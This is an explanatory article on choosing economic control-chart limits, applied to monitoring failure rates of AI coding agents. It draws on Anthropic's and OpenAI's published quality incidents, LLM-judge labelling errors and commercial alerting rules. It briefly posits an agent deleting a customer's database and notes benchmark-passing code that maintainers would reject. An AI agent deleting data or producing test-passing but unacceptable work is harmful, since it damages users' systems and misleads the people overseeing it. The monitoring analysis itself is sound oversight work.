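There is less evidence from real operations. Gribbin describes a 1978 field experiment in which Frederic Jacobs compared the errors and costs of six models, ranging from a control chart to dynamic programming. No single model was consistently best, but those that used several observations did somewhat better as a group than those that used one. Jacobs studied physical quantities instead of dollar costs, so the result may not apply to cost reports.

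### What happens when the figures are wrong?

*A model for the investigation of cost variances* (1982) criticized the complex models for requiring precise inputs that were difficult, if not impossible, to obtain. Magee (1977), in *Cost Control with Imperfect Parameter Knowledge*, estimated the loss from getting these inputs wrong and proposed a model in which managers also use investigations to learn how the process behaves.

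Gribbin checked whether real costs followed the normal curve, using weekly labour overruns from 14 departments of a manufacturing plant. One of his tests rejected normality in six departments when he measured overruns in dollars, and in 12 when he measured them as percentages of the standard. But wrongly assuming a normal distribution raised the calculated costs by no more than about 6 per cent, and often not at all.

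Errors in estimating the standard deviation could be much more expensive. In one case, a shift added $20 a month and an investigation cost $30. If the true standard deviation was $10 but the manager believed it was $30, the yearly cost rose from $83 to $200. In other cases, where investigations were cheap and shifts frequent, the same error made almost no difference. Any limit measured in sigmas depends on a good estimate of sigma, so Shewhart's three-sigma rule doesn't protect against this error.

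Accountants used these methods even less than factories seem to have. Koehler looked for firms that used statistical limits for overruns and found none. He thought many accountants lacked the training, or had never recognised chance as a reason for variation. The cost of installing a system was probably not the main obstacle. Justin Davidson, a partner in the accounting firm Touche Ross, told him it would be about $5,000 to $10,000, and that a quarter of companies with standard costs already had staff who could do the work.

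Magee suggested that managers might have good reasons to prefer simple rules. A manager whose bosses look at operating results or how often the department meets its budget doesn't necessarily gain by minimising the company's total cost. Even a manager who cares about all the costs might choose a simpler rule, since a complex one takes time and money to run.

### Three as a default

A manager who knows none of the costs needs default limits. The next table shows how much each default adds to the part of the cost that depends on the design, across all nine combinations in the factory table. In those combinations, a search costs as much as 10, 100 or 1,000 samples, and the shift is two, three or four sigmas.

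| Default limit | Average penalty | Worst penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 sigmas | 34% | 138% |
| 3 sigmas | 19% | 68% |
| 3.5 sigmas | 39% | 163% |

Three sigma has the lowest average penalty and the smallest worst-case penalty of these defaults. This supports Shewhart's choice, but the result depends on the range of conditions compared. The best limit in the middle case is 2.84 sigmas, so the comparison is bound to favour a default close to three. With cheaper searches or smaller shifts, a narrower default would do better.

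A manager who knows even one rough fact about costs can improve on three-sigma limits. For example, when a needless search costs only about as much as ten samples, two-sigma limits add at most 9 per cent to costs for the three sizes of shift in the table, while three-sigma limits add up to 68 per cent.

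## What do false alarms and missed shifts cost when AI agents fail more often?

An AI agent uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read a program's files, edit them and run tests. Agents fail at some tasks even when nothing has changed, so the people who run them face Shewhart's problem of telling whether a bad day is due to chance or worth investigating.

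They can plot the share of tasks that fail in each day or batch. This is a fraction defective, like the monthly figures for Type A and Type B, so its sigma has the same formula. If an agent attempts 400 tasks a day and normally fails 10 per cent of them, sigma is √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points. A lasting rise to 13 per cent is a shift of two sigmas. The formula holds only if tasks fail independently, so sigma will be larger if, say, one faulty server can spoil many tasks on the same day.

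### Who pays for which mistake?

For an agent, the search cost F covers the engineers' time, the delay to their other work, and the cost of withdrawing a new version that turns out to be fine. The loss rate L is the number of extra failures per day multiplied by the average harm of each. In the example, a rise to 13 per cent means 12 extra failures a day. If each wastes half an hour of a programmer's time, worth $50, L is $600 a day.

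The average harm is hard to estimate because failures differ so much. Most might waste a few minutes, but an agent that deletes the wrong files could do more damage than hundreds of ordinary failures. Either kind of failure counts as one failed task on the chart, so L can rise while the plotted share stays the same.

The developer bears nearly all of F, whereas users bear most of L. A developer who counts only its own costs will therefore choose wider limits than one who also counts its users' losses. The developer still loses something when quality falls. During a bad spell for Claude Code in spring 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

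### Faults that lasted for weeks

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse or inconsistent answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem looked like normal variation at first, but the cause was three bugs in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) dates one bug from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September.

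The longer-lasting bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of the company's account. If 0.8 per cent of tasks had gone wrong as a result, the failure rate in the example would have risen by only half a sigma. But an agent may send dozens of requests in one task. If 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted at random, about a third of tasks with 50 requests would have contained at least one misrouted request.

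A bad request doesn't always ruin the task. In the blog post *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company as saying that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules that restrict engineers' access to users' conversations also slowed the investigation.

The next well-documented case led to the cancellations. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes. On 4 March 2026 the company reduced the model's default amount of reasoning because long waits had made the program appear frozen. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep messages short, which made the agent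 worse at coding.

| Fault | Published size | Duration | What revealed it | Time to find the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, 2025 | 0.8% of requests, later 16% in the worst hour | 30 days | Users' reports | Under two weeks for all the 2025 bugs, once Anthropic had opened an incident |
| Less reasoning, 2026 | None | 34 days | Users' reports | No search needed, since Anthropic had announced the change |
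| Forgotten reasoning, 2026 | None | 15 days | Users' reports | Over a week |
| Shorter messages, 2026 | 3% drop on one evaluation | 4 days | Wider tests during the investigation | Not stated |

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback. The forgetting bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments hid it from most of the company's staff. The instruction about short messages had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found the 3 per cent drop only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

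A three-point drop is hard to detect without many tasks. Marginlab, an independent tracker, runs Claude Code on 50 programming problems a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must be about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level with 50 problems, 4.8 with 350 and 2.3 with 1,400. By those figures, Marginlab would need two to three weeks to detect a three-point drop.

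Engineers end outright failures much sooner. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) describes a network mistake on 14 December 2025 that prevented requests from completing. The company reversed it and restored service within 78 minutes. In *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026), 27 minutes after the first notice, Anthropic announced that engineers had identified the problem. OpenAI's *Elevated Codex Error Rate* (2026) reports a remedy an hour and 43 minutes after an investigation began.

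Software can count outright failures immediately because they produce error messages, but a bad answer has to be recognised as bad before it can be counted. The misrouting bug lasted more than 500 times as long as the December outage. A chart of failed tasks would be most useful for faults that produce bad answers without error messages, provided somebody can label the failures correctly.

### How often do shifts begin?

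The shift rate λ depends largely on how often people change the agent. All three Claude Code faults of 2026 began with a deliberate change. When OpenAI's servers wrongly rejected Codex requests, OpenAI traced the incident to a new configuration. The software that supplies the model's instructions and tools also matters. In *Don't Blame the LLM*, a blog post about a study of this software, Vaughan (2026) reports that upgrading it changes the quality of an agent's work unpredictably.

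A developer can estimate λ by multiplying the number of changes per day by the proportion that are harmful. If the developer makes one change a day and one in 50 is harmful, a shift begins every 50 days on average. The risk is concentrated just after each change, whereas Duncan's model assumes a constant rate. A rise in failures the day after a release is therefore more likely to signal a real shift than the same rise in a week without changes.

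Anthropic's published record shows six faults (the three bugs of 2025 and the three changes of 2026) in the 258 days from 5 August 2025 to 20 April 2026, or roughly one every 43 days. There may have been more, since the company can't report faults nobody found. But the six affected different models and products, so any one user probably encountered fewer.

At least one of these faults was present on about 72 of the 258 days. That is too often for the simple cost formula, which treats shifts as rare, so Duncan's full formula would fit better.

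Customers who build an agent on another company's model have a harder time estimating λ. They can count their own changes to prompts and tools, but they may not know when the supplier has changed something.

### A search that found no single cause

Users began complaining about Codex around the launch of a new model in mid-September 2025, although OpenAI saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own use or its main product statistics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's investigation that autumn, which turned out to be nearly unnecessary.

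The team moved all of OpenAI's internal use to the setup its customers used, removed more than 60 optional settings, and began sorting through over 100 reported issues a day. A dedicated squad spent Monday to Friday proposing explanations and testing them one by one. Engineers also re-reviewed more than 100 code changes and evaluated many earlier versions of the program.

They found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected under 0.25 per cent of sessions. Users' habits had also changed. More sessions had grown so long that the agent had to replace the conversation with a summary, and performance fell with each summary. A change in users' habits can raise the failure rate even when the developer has changed nothing, and then there is no faulty version to withdraw.

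Tibo doesn't give the size of the squad. If it had five engineers costing $150 an hour each, their week cost $30,000, not counting everyone else's time. Some of their work led to improvements, so F was smaller than the total cost. Neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's of the 2026 faults gives a dollar figure for the engineers' time or the users' losses. The dollar amounts here are therefore illustrations, and a developer would need to substitute its own.

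The search also missed one cause of slow work. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by Fitch, a programmer outside the company, traces it to a security measure in a version released on 1 October 2025. The measure removed settings that some users' programs needed to find fast mathematical libraries, so the programs fell back on slower ones without warning. In Fitch's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI merged a fix on 9 January 2026, a day after Fitch reported the cause and 100 days after the release.

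Only users with certain setups had this problem, so it doesn't explain all the complaints. But it shows why a developer shouldn't record every unsuccessful search as a false alarm. A developer who does will overestimate how often alarms are false and may set the limits too wide.

### Can AI systems find the cause?

Cheaper diagnosis would lower F, and developers already use AI for some of the work. Tibo credits Codex with helping to run evaluations, analyse data and add measurements to obscure parts of the system. Even with that help, a squad spent a week working full-time on the search.

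Anthropic reported a more direct test, in which it gave its automated reviewer the code changes behind the forgetting bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used the Opus 4.7 model and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, since people had taken over a week to find and confirm the bug, but it is only one bug, and the company already knew which changes to examine.

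Anthropic didn't say what the review cost or how often it flagged harmless changes. The false alarm rate matters a great deal when harmful changes are rare. Suppose one change in 50 is harmful, and a reviewer flags 90 per cent of the harmful changes and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about 16 per cent of its warnings would be right, and engineers would have to check the rest.

The accuracy of a search also affects the cost of missed shifts. The cost formula assumes that a search always finds a real shift. If it succeeds only with probability s, and engineers wait for the next alarm after each failure, the shift lasts an average of 1/(ds) days instead of 1/d. With three-sigma limits and a two-sigma shift, a search that succeeds half the time doubles that average from 6.3 to 12.6 days. A cheap but unreliable search could therefore cost more overall than a thorough one.

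AI may also be making some searches harder. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports on a survey that found coding agents had sped up writing code but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which sells AI-powered tools for finding the causes of faults, commissioned the survey, so it had an interest in that result.

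### Rolling back before anyone knows the cause

Software developers can often restore an earlier version, which a factory can't do with a worn tool. If a recent change caused the shift, this rollback stops the loss before anyone understands why the shift happened. In podcast notes on Anthropic's 2025 bugs, BoundaryML (2025) quotes the rule "Don't be a hero, roll back", which it attributes to Amazon's cloud business.

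At the bottle plant, losses built up while engineers looked for the cause, and no choice of control limit could reduce those losses. With AI agents, a rollback can reduce them by stopping the loss before engineers find the cause.

Rolling back an agent and searching for the cause of a shift need separate thresholds. Suppose a shift costs $600 a day and would last another 15 days if left alone. Rolling back at once would save $9,000. If a rollback costs $500, mostly in lost benefits from the new version, it pays when the probability of a real shift exceeds 500/9,000, or about 6 per cent. A search costing $3,200 can save only $7,800 if it takes two days, because the losses continue in the meantime, so it pays only when that probability exceeds about 41 per cent. Between 6 and 41 per cent, the developer should roll back without starting a search.

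After a rollback, searching for the cause is worth only what the developer would gain by getting the new version working. That gain might be large for a major new model, but very small for an instruction to write shorter messages.

The rollback is a poor test of the cause, because if Tuesday's failure rate was unusually high by chance, Wednesday's will probably be lower even without a rollback. A better test is to run both versions at once and assign tasks to them at random. With 200 tasks a day for each version and a normal failure rate of 10 per cent, a difference of three percentage points between their failure rates is one sigma of the difference after one day and three sigmas after nine days.

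Some rollbacks have drawbacks, and others are impossible. Restoring the longer reasoning in Claude Code also brought back longer waits. When several changes overlap, it is unclear which one to reverse. Anthropic said its three changes, each affecting different users at different times, together looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Customers can sometimes keep an older version of the software around the model, as Vaughan recommends for Codex, but that doesn't protect them from faults on the supplier's servers. A rollback also doesn't repair bad code the agent has already written.

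### When the labels are wrong

Checking by hand whether each task failed would be slow and expensive, so developers often use automated tests or another AI model as a judge. Both make mistakes that distort the chart.

Suppose the judge labels a proportion u of real failures as failures, and also a proportion v of successes. If the true failure rate is p, the plotted rate is

v + (u − v)p.

Any change in p therefore appears on the chart multiplied by u − v. With u = 0.8 and v = 0.1, a failure rate of 10 per cent appears as 17 per cent, and a rise of 3 points appears as 2.1. Sigma also grows from 1.5 to 1.9 points for 400 tasks, so the rise shrinks from 2 sigmas to 1.1. With three-sigma limits, the average time to detect it increases from about 6 days to 33. To make up for the labelling errors, the developer would need about 1,280 labelled tasks a day instead of 400.

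*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found a much larger distortion in an experiment where agents answered questions using simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. In some runs, Gurram changed one detail in the agent's first tool call, so that it requested, for example, Manchester's weather instead of London's. Because the tools were simulated, a program could work out the right result and compare the agent's actions and answer with it.

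Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the change raised the error rate from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent according to this program, but only from 67.2 to 69.7 per cent according to a panel of three AI judges. If the judges' own error rates were the same in both conditions, they marked about 73 per cent of wrong answers as wrong, but also about 61 per cent of right ones. For the rise to equal two sigma, a chart would need about 21 tasks per point with the program's labels and about 1,400 with the judges'.

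For one model, DeepSeek-V3, the panel even reported an improvement of 6.3 points where the program found that errors had risen by 32.6 points. The judges had only a description of each task, not the correct result, and the models are now old. Better-informed judges would probably do much better, but the experiment is still a good reason to test a judge on known failures before relying on its chart.

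Changing the judge can also set off an alarm when the agent hasn't changed. Gurram tried 17 combinations of judge and instructions on the same 100 answers. Agreement with human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who rewords the judge's instructions should therefore relabel some old tasks and recalculate the centre line.

Automated tests can also pass code that people would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared the automatic grader of a well-known programming benchmark with the judgment of maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the grader's. A constant gap would do little harm to a control chart, because it would mostly shift the centre line. But if a new version of the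 agent wrote more code that passed the tests but that maintainers would reject, real failures would rise while the chart stayed level. METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate improved more slowly than the automatic scores, with a difference of 9.6 percentage points a year, though it is less confident in this result.

Labels also affect decisions about safeguards. Gurram tested a simple monitor that withholds an agent's answer after a second tool error, or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. The monitor takes about seven millionths of a second per task. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8 to 32.8 per cent, as judged by crude word matching. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced the share to 37.1 per cent, so most of the improvement came from answering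 less often.

On three other models, the answers the monitor withheld were no more likely to be wrong than answers picked at random. The monitor's apparent advantage on GPT-4o-mini also disappeared when Gurram relabelled those runs with the more reliable program. The monitor had withheld 186 answers. Without it, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than the 130 expected from a random choice. Some of that difference may be due to variation between runs.

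A developer who installed such a monitor and plotted only wrong answers would see a large improvement. If the developer also counted withheld answers as failures, the failure rate would rise from 70 to 91 per cent. By the program's labels, the agent completed 144 of 475 tasks correctly without the monitor and 41 with it.

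## What limits would this logic set for AI agents?

In this made-up example, an agent attempts 600 tasks a day and normally fails 4 per cent of them, or 24. Sigma is √(0.04 × 0.96/600), or 0.8 percentage points. The developer wants to detect any lasting rise to 6 per cent, which is a shift of 2.5 sigmas and means 12 extra failures a day. Such a shift begins once in 50 days on average, so λ is 0.02, and a needless search costs $2,000.

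The chart needs only an upper limit, because a fall in failures doesn't need an urgent search. The daily cost is again C(k) = F·α + λL/d, where α is the area under the normal curve above the limit and d is that area after the average rises by 2.5 sigmas.

### Three prices for a failure

The cost of a failure is probably the input the developer knows least well, so the table gives the daily cost C(k) for failures that cost $2, $20 and $200 each. The corresponding values of L are $24, $240 and $2,400 a day.

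| k | α | d | $2 failures | $20 failures | $200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28% | 69% | $46.19 | $52.44 | $114.92 |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 50% | $13.38 | $22.02 | $108.42 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 31% | $4.26 | $18.26 | $158.27 |
| 3.5 | 0.023% | 16% | $3.49 | $30.72 | $303.01 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 6.7% | $7.25 | $71.91 | $718.55 |

With a single limit, the equation for the best k loses its factor of 2 and becomes k = δ/2 + (1/δ) ln[F·d²/(λL)]. Solving it gives these limits:

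| Cost of a failure | Best k | Limit on the failure rate | Lowest daily cost | Extra cost of three sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 3.32 | 6.7% | $3.23 | 32% |
| $20 | 2.85 | 6.3% | $17.59 | 4% |
| $200 | 2.30 | 5.8% | $104.31 | 52% |

A hundredfold difference in the cost of a failure moves the limit by only one sigma. Three sigma is the best limit when a failure costs about $10, and it adds no more than about 9 per cent to the cost when a failure costs between $4 and $30.

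When failures are cheap, the loss in dollars is small even if the percentage looks large. With $2 failures, using three sigma wastes about a dollar a day, so the savings from a better limit would take more than a year to cover the cost of an engineer's afternoon spent calculating it. With $200 failures, three sigma wastes $54 a day, or nearly $20,000 a year, because the average shift lasts 3.2 days instead of 1.7.

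### Counting the failures exactly

These results use the normal curve, but failures come in whole numbers and their distribution has a longer upper tail. On this chart, a three-sigma limit triggers an alarm at 39 or more failures. If tasks fail independently, the exact binomial probability of 39 or more failures is 0.24 per cent, nearly twice the 0.135 per cent in the table.

The developer can avoid the approximation by trying each whole number of failures in the cost formula. The best rule is then to search at 42 failures when each costs $2, at 39 (the three-sigma limit) when each costs $20, and at 36 when each costs $200. The three-sigma rule costs 75 per cent more than the minimum with $2 failures and 33 per cent more with $200 failures. Its extra false alarms add most to the cost where a search is expensive compared with the failures it might prevent.

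Variation in the work is probably a bigger problem than the shape of the curve. Laney (2006), in *Improved Control Charts for Attributes*, argued that charts of this kind often give too many false alarms because the underlying rate changes over time for ordinary reasons. An agent might get harder tasks on some days, for example. Suppose its normal failure rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Combined with the binomial scatter of 0.8 points, this makes the true sigma 1.0 point. A limit at 6.4 per cent, which is three sigmas out if only the binomial scatter is counted, is then only 2.4 sigmas out and gives six times as many false alarms as the normal curve predicts for three sigmas.

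With $20 failures, the best limit on such a chart rises from 6.3 to 6.65 per cent, and keeping the 6.3 per cent limit would cost about 31 per cent more. The developer should therefore estimate sigma from the scatter of the daily figures over a quiet period, and compare it with the binomial formula before trusting either.

The centre line is an estimate too. Wang (2009), in *Comparison of p control charts for low defective rate*, calculated false alarm rates for samples of 20 and 50 pieces and found the usual limits unsatisfactory when the defective rate is both small and unknown. One reason is that a baseline with almost no defective pieces produces very narrow limits. The problem is milder with 600 tasks a day, but it remains. If the developer estimates the 4 per cent from a single day's tasks, the average false alarm probability at three sigma rises to about 1.7 per cent. A baseline of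 30 days reduces it to 0.16 per cent.

### Other shifts, and rarer ones

Since λ and L enter the formula only as a product, a mistake about how often shifts begin has the same effect as an equal mistake about what they cost. With $20 failures, the best k is 2.69 if a shift begins every 25 days, 2.85 if every 50, 3.00 if every 100, and 3.32 if every 500, as in the $2 row above. A developer who is wrong about λ by a factor of two would therefore set k only about 0.15 too high or too low.

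The size of the shift matters more. A rise to 8 per cent is a shift of five sigmas, for which the best limit is 3.54 sigmas. A three-sigma limit costs 17 per cent more because it causes more needless searches, and the wider limit would still catch a shift this large.

A rise to only 5 per cent is a shift of 1.25 sigmas, which a three-sigma limit would take 25 days on average to detect. A shift would then be present a third of the time, which is too often for the simple formula to apply. With Duncan's full formula, the best k is about 2.5, and a three-sigma limit costs about 42 per cent more than that.

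Nobody knows in advance how large the rise will be. If the developer sets the limit for a rise to 6 per cent, the cost is about 20 per cent above the lowest achievable when the actual rise is to 5 per cent, and about 31 per cent above it when the rise is to 8 per cent. Both increases are tolerable for a single limit that has to cover rises of any size.

### When a search costs $20

Automated diagnosis could make searches far cheaper. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an AI agent that investigates incidents for $0.0083 per second of work. An eight-minute investigation costs about $4, and a 40-minute one about $20. F is higher than this price because customers pay separately for the agent's data queries and somebody still has to read the result.

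Suppose F is nevertheless $20 and failures cost $200 each. The best k falls to 0.86, a limit of 4.7 per cent. The agent would then have a false alarm about once every five days. That would be intolerable if people had to investigate each one, but here it costs only $4 a day. Three-sigma limits would cost $156 a day, nearly three times the minimum of $54.

Fine-tuning this limit saves little, since any k between 0.5 and 1.5 keeps the cost within about 7 per cent of the minimum. Of the $54, $48 comes from waiting a day for the first figure after a shift begins. The developer can reduce that $48 by checking more often, but not by changing k.

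If the developer plots a point every six hours, each point covers 150 tasks and the shift shrinks to 1.25 sigmas. The best k is then about 1.15, and the daily cost drops from $54 to $32. (Exact counts give $56 and $34.) Dividing the day further doesn't help, because each point then holds too little information. Hourly points would cost about $37 a day.

Frequent checking saves money here only because each search is cheap. If a search cost $2,000, plotting a point every six hours instead of daily would raise the lowest achievable cost from $104 to $161 a day. A chart that judges each point separately ignores the previous points, so the developer has to choose between many false alarms and slow detection. A CUSUM chart partly avoids this by keeping a running total. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses one to follow the steps within a single agent's task, because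 slow drift leaves each step close to what the previous ones predict, and a method with a short memory misses it.

The developer could also create data instead of waiting for it. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run online services, recommends artificial traffic for services with few real requests. For an agent, that would mean running a set of test tasks after every release. If the developer releases a new version daily and tests it on 600 tasks, even a perfect test could save no more than the $54, so each task would have to cost less than 9 cents. Many agent tasks cost more than that, so a smaller test of the riskiest changes may be the better purchase.

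### One limit for software, another for people

Automated diagnosis won't find every cause, so the developer also needs people, whose time still costs $2,000 a search. This suggests two limits. A point above the lower limit, k₁, starts the automatic check. If the check finds nothing and the point is also above the higher limit, k₂, people investigate.

Let c be the cost of the automatic check and s the proportion of shifts whose cause it can find. The daily cost is

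c·α₁ + sλL/d₁ + F·α₂ + (1 − s)λL/d₂.

The first two terms depend only on k₁ and the last two only on k₂. The developer can therefore solve for each limit separately with the one-limit equation, using c and sλ for the lower limit and F and (1 − s)λ for the upper.

With $200 failures, a $20 check and s equal to one half, the automatic check should run above 1.1 sigmas and people should search above 2.5. Using exact counts, these limits are 29 and 37 failures a day. The automatic check then runs needlessly about once a week, and people search needlessly about once in five months. The total cost is $89 a day, compared with $104 when people do everything. People also make half as many justified searches, which saves another $20 a day that C(k) doesn't include.

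People should wait longer before stepping in when the automatic check is better. If the check can find nine causes in ten, the upper limit moves out to 2.85 sigmas, because few of the remaining shifts need people.

The formula assumes that the check never reports a cause when nothing is wrong. Suppose it does so in one of every ten needless checks, and the developer responds each time with a rollback that costs $500. A needless check then costs $70 on average instead of $20, and the lower limit rises from 1.1 to about 1.5 sigmas. The rule also assumes, optimistically, that people will find any cause the software can't.

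Accountants have considered a similar division. *An evaluation of alternative cost variance investigation models* compares the usual rule, which allows only a full investigation or none, with one that also allows a partial investigation. It applies both rules to four models, including a simple control chart.

In *Fire Now, Fire Later*, Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019) designed several types of alarm for business processes, each with a different response, such as a phone call or a discount sent by email. Their cost model includes the intervention, the bad outcome it may prevent, and compensation for unnecessary interventions. They chose the thresholds by testing them on records of past cases. Costs were lower when the threshold could change as a case progressed, and also when the system delayed an alarm instead of raising it as soon as the estimated probability crossed the threshold.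 Each alarm concerns a single case, such as one person's unemployment benefit, so the results don't apply directly to a chart of failure rates.

### Two hundred charts

A company may run many agents, or chart one agent separately for each customer or type of task. With upper limits at three sigmas, 200 daily charts would give 0.27 false alarms a day under the normal approximation, or about one every four days. The exact calculation for this agent gives 0.49 a day, or about one every two days.

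If the total cost of 200 charts is simply the sum of their separate costs, the k that minimises each cost also minimises the total, so having more charts is not a reason to widen the limits. More charts bring more false alarms, but also proportionally more real shifts to find. If each of the 200 has a shift every 50 days, four real shifts begin every day, and with limits at 2.85 sigmas about nine alarms in ten are real.

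Engineers often set a target for the total number of false alarms instead. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a data centre in space with 100,000 sensor channels, each tested once a second, would need limits of 6.8 sigma to keep false alerts to 0.1 a day. Limits that wide can make slowly developing faults hard to detect. The paper recommends combining evidence at several levels rather than relying on one threshold per channel.

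Holding the 200 agent charts to the same 0.1 false alarms a day would widen their limits to 3.3 sigmas. If each failure costs $20, the wider limits would save about $670 a day in needless searches but add about $1,830 a day in failures that continue for longer.

If investigators are scarce, a false alarm also delays the search for a real shift on another chart, so the limits should be wider. Suppose failures cost $200 and a needless search occupies the only free team for a day while one real shift waits. The cost of a false alarm, F, rises from $2,000 to $4,400, and the best k rises from 2.3 to 2.5. With three shifts waiting, F is $9,200 and the best k is about 2.7. If real shifts keep arriving faster than the team can deal with them, changing the limits won't help, and the company needs more investigators or fewer harmful releases.

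A fixed limit also stays the same however busy the team is that day. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021), a study from the bank JPMorgan Chase, tested thresholds that adapt as suspicious events arrive. On public fraud data, these thresholds detected nearly as much as a method that saw all the events before choosing which to inspect, especially when inspectors could check very few.

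Adding up the costs of each chart separately also overlooks causes that affect many charts at once, such as an update to the model behind all 200 agents. If the agents' failures are otherwise independent, pooling the charts reduces sigma by a factor of √200, from 0.8 points to 0.06. A rise of 0.2 points in every agent's failure rate is invisible on a single chart, but it is 3.5 sigmas on the pooled chart. Adding a pooled chart therefore takes little extra work, and it can also stop 200 teams from searching separately for the same fault.

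### One catastrophic failure

If the agent deletes a customer's database and fails at 23 other tasks on the same day, the day's point falls on the centre line.

The developer should investigate anyway, for the usual economic reason. If a repeat would cost $1 million, a $2,000 search is worthwhile when it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of preventing the repeat. Almost any search into a failure that has already happened will meet that standard. By Shewhart's definition, a cause worth the cost of finding is assignable, even if every point on the chart is inside the limits.

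A chart of the total failure rate could not detect rare, costly failures such as deletions in time. If deletions happen once in 60,000 tasks, they raise the failure rate by less than 0.002 percentage points, but the expected loss is $10,000 a day, more than four times the loss from 12 extra failures at $200 each.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that monitoring based on averages creates false confidence in agents whose outputs are hard to score. It sorts failures by severity, adapting failure mode and effects analysis, which safety-critical industries use to rank the ways a system can fail. Google also accepts that it may make sense to investigate every failed request when each one is valuable and nobody retries it. It adds that an alert in such cases comes too late, which is a good reason to limit in advance what an agent can delete.

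### How do current alerts compare?

Companies that sell monitoring tools for agents mostly let the customer choose a fixed threshold. LangChain, whose LangSmith product records what agents do, offers windows of five or 15 minutes and shows an alert that is triggered when more than 5 per cent of runs in five minutes end in errors. Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, gives an example that is triggered when there are at least 20 runs and more than 10 per cent of them fail. The window can be the last hour. Google Cloud's *Configure quality alerts* includes an alert for when average task success is below 80 per cent over 30 minutes.

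The next table applies these examples to the invented agent, assuming that its 600 tasks arrive evenly through the day, that the windows don't overlap, and that the software recognises every failure.

| Rule | Failures needed for an alarm | False alarms per day | Alarms per day after a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5% in five minutes | 1 of about 2 | 23 | 34 |
| Over 10% in an hour | 3 of 25 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
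| Success below 80% in 30 minutes | 3 of 12 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Three sigma, daily | 39 of 600 | 0.002 | 0.33 |

For an agent that does so few tasks, the first rule would trigger an alarm for almost every failure. The second would cost about $3,700 a day if people investigated each false alarm, or $37 if a $20 search were used instead. These rules illustrate how to use the software, and Elastic calls its own "starting points, not tested rules". But a customer who copied one would get a false alarm rate that depends mainly on how many tasks the agent does. The 5 per cent rule would suit an agent that does thousands of tasks every five minutes much better.

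Some tools do measure scatter. According to SAS's *PCHART Statement*, its program for charting the fraction defective uses three-sigma limits by default and offers probability limits as an alternative. Amazon's alarm for unusual measurements has a default band of two standard deviations, according to AWS's *class AnomalyDetectionAlarm (construct)*. Neither default is based on a customer's costs. If an hourly measure followed the normal curve, Amazon's band would give about one false alarm a day.

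Google's method for online services comes closer to an economic rule. Engineers agree on a target, such as 99.9 per cent of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget, the number of failures they are prepared to accept. Google suggests calling an engineer at once if the service uses 2 per cent of the budget in one hour or 5 per cent in six hours, and opening an ordinary ticket if it uses 10 per cent in three days. The urgent, more expensive response thus requires a much higher failure rate than the ticket. The two-stage rule ranks its responses in the same way, although Google's thresholds depend on how soon the budget will run out.

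Suppose the invented agent has a target of 95 per cent success. The first two rules would call an engineer only when failures reach 72 per cent in an hour or 30 per cent in six hours, so they would catch only severe problems. The ticket rule requires a three-day average above 5 per cent, which for 1,800 tasks is about 2.2 sigmas above the agent's normal failure rate of 4 per cent. If the failure rate rose to 6 per cent, the average would cross that limit after about a day and a half. This is sensible, but it depends on the developer's choice of target. If the target were 96 per cent, the agent's normal performance, the three-day average would exceed the limit about half the time with nothing wrong.

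Google calls its percentages reasonable starting numbers and says the right ones depend on the service and on how many calls its engineers already get. It also advises setting targets in proportion to the harm a failed request causes. The engineers' workload and the harm from failures therefore influence the rule, but nobody calculates a threshold from them.

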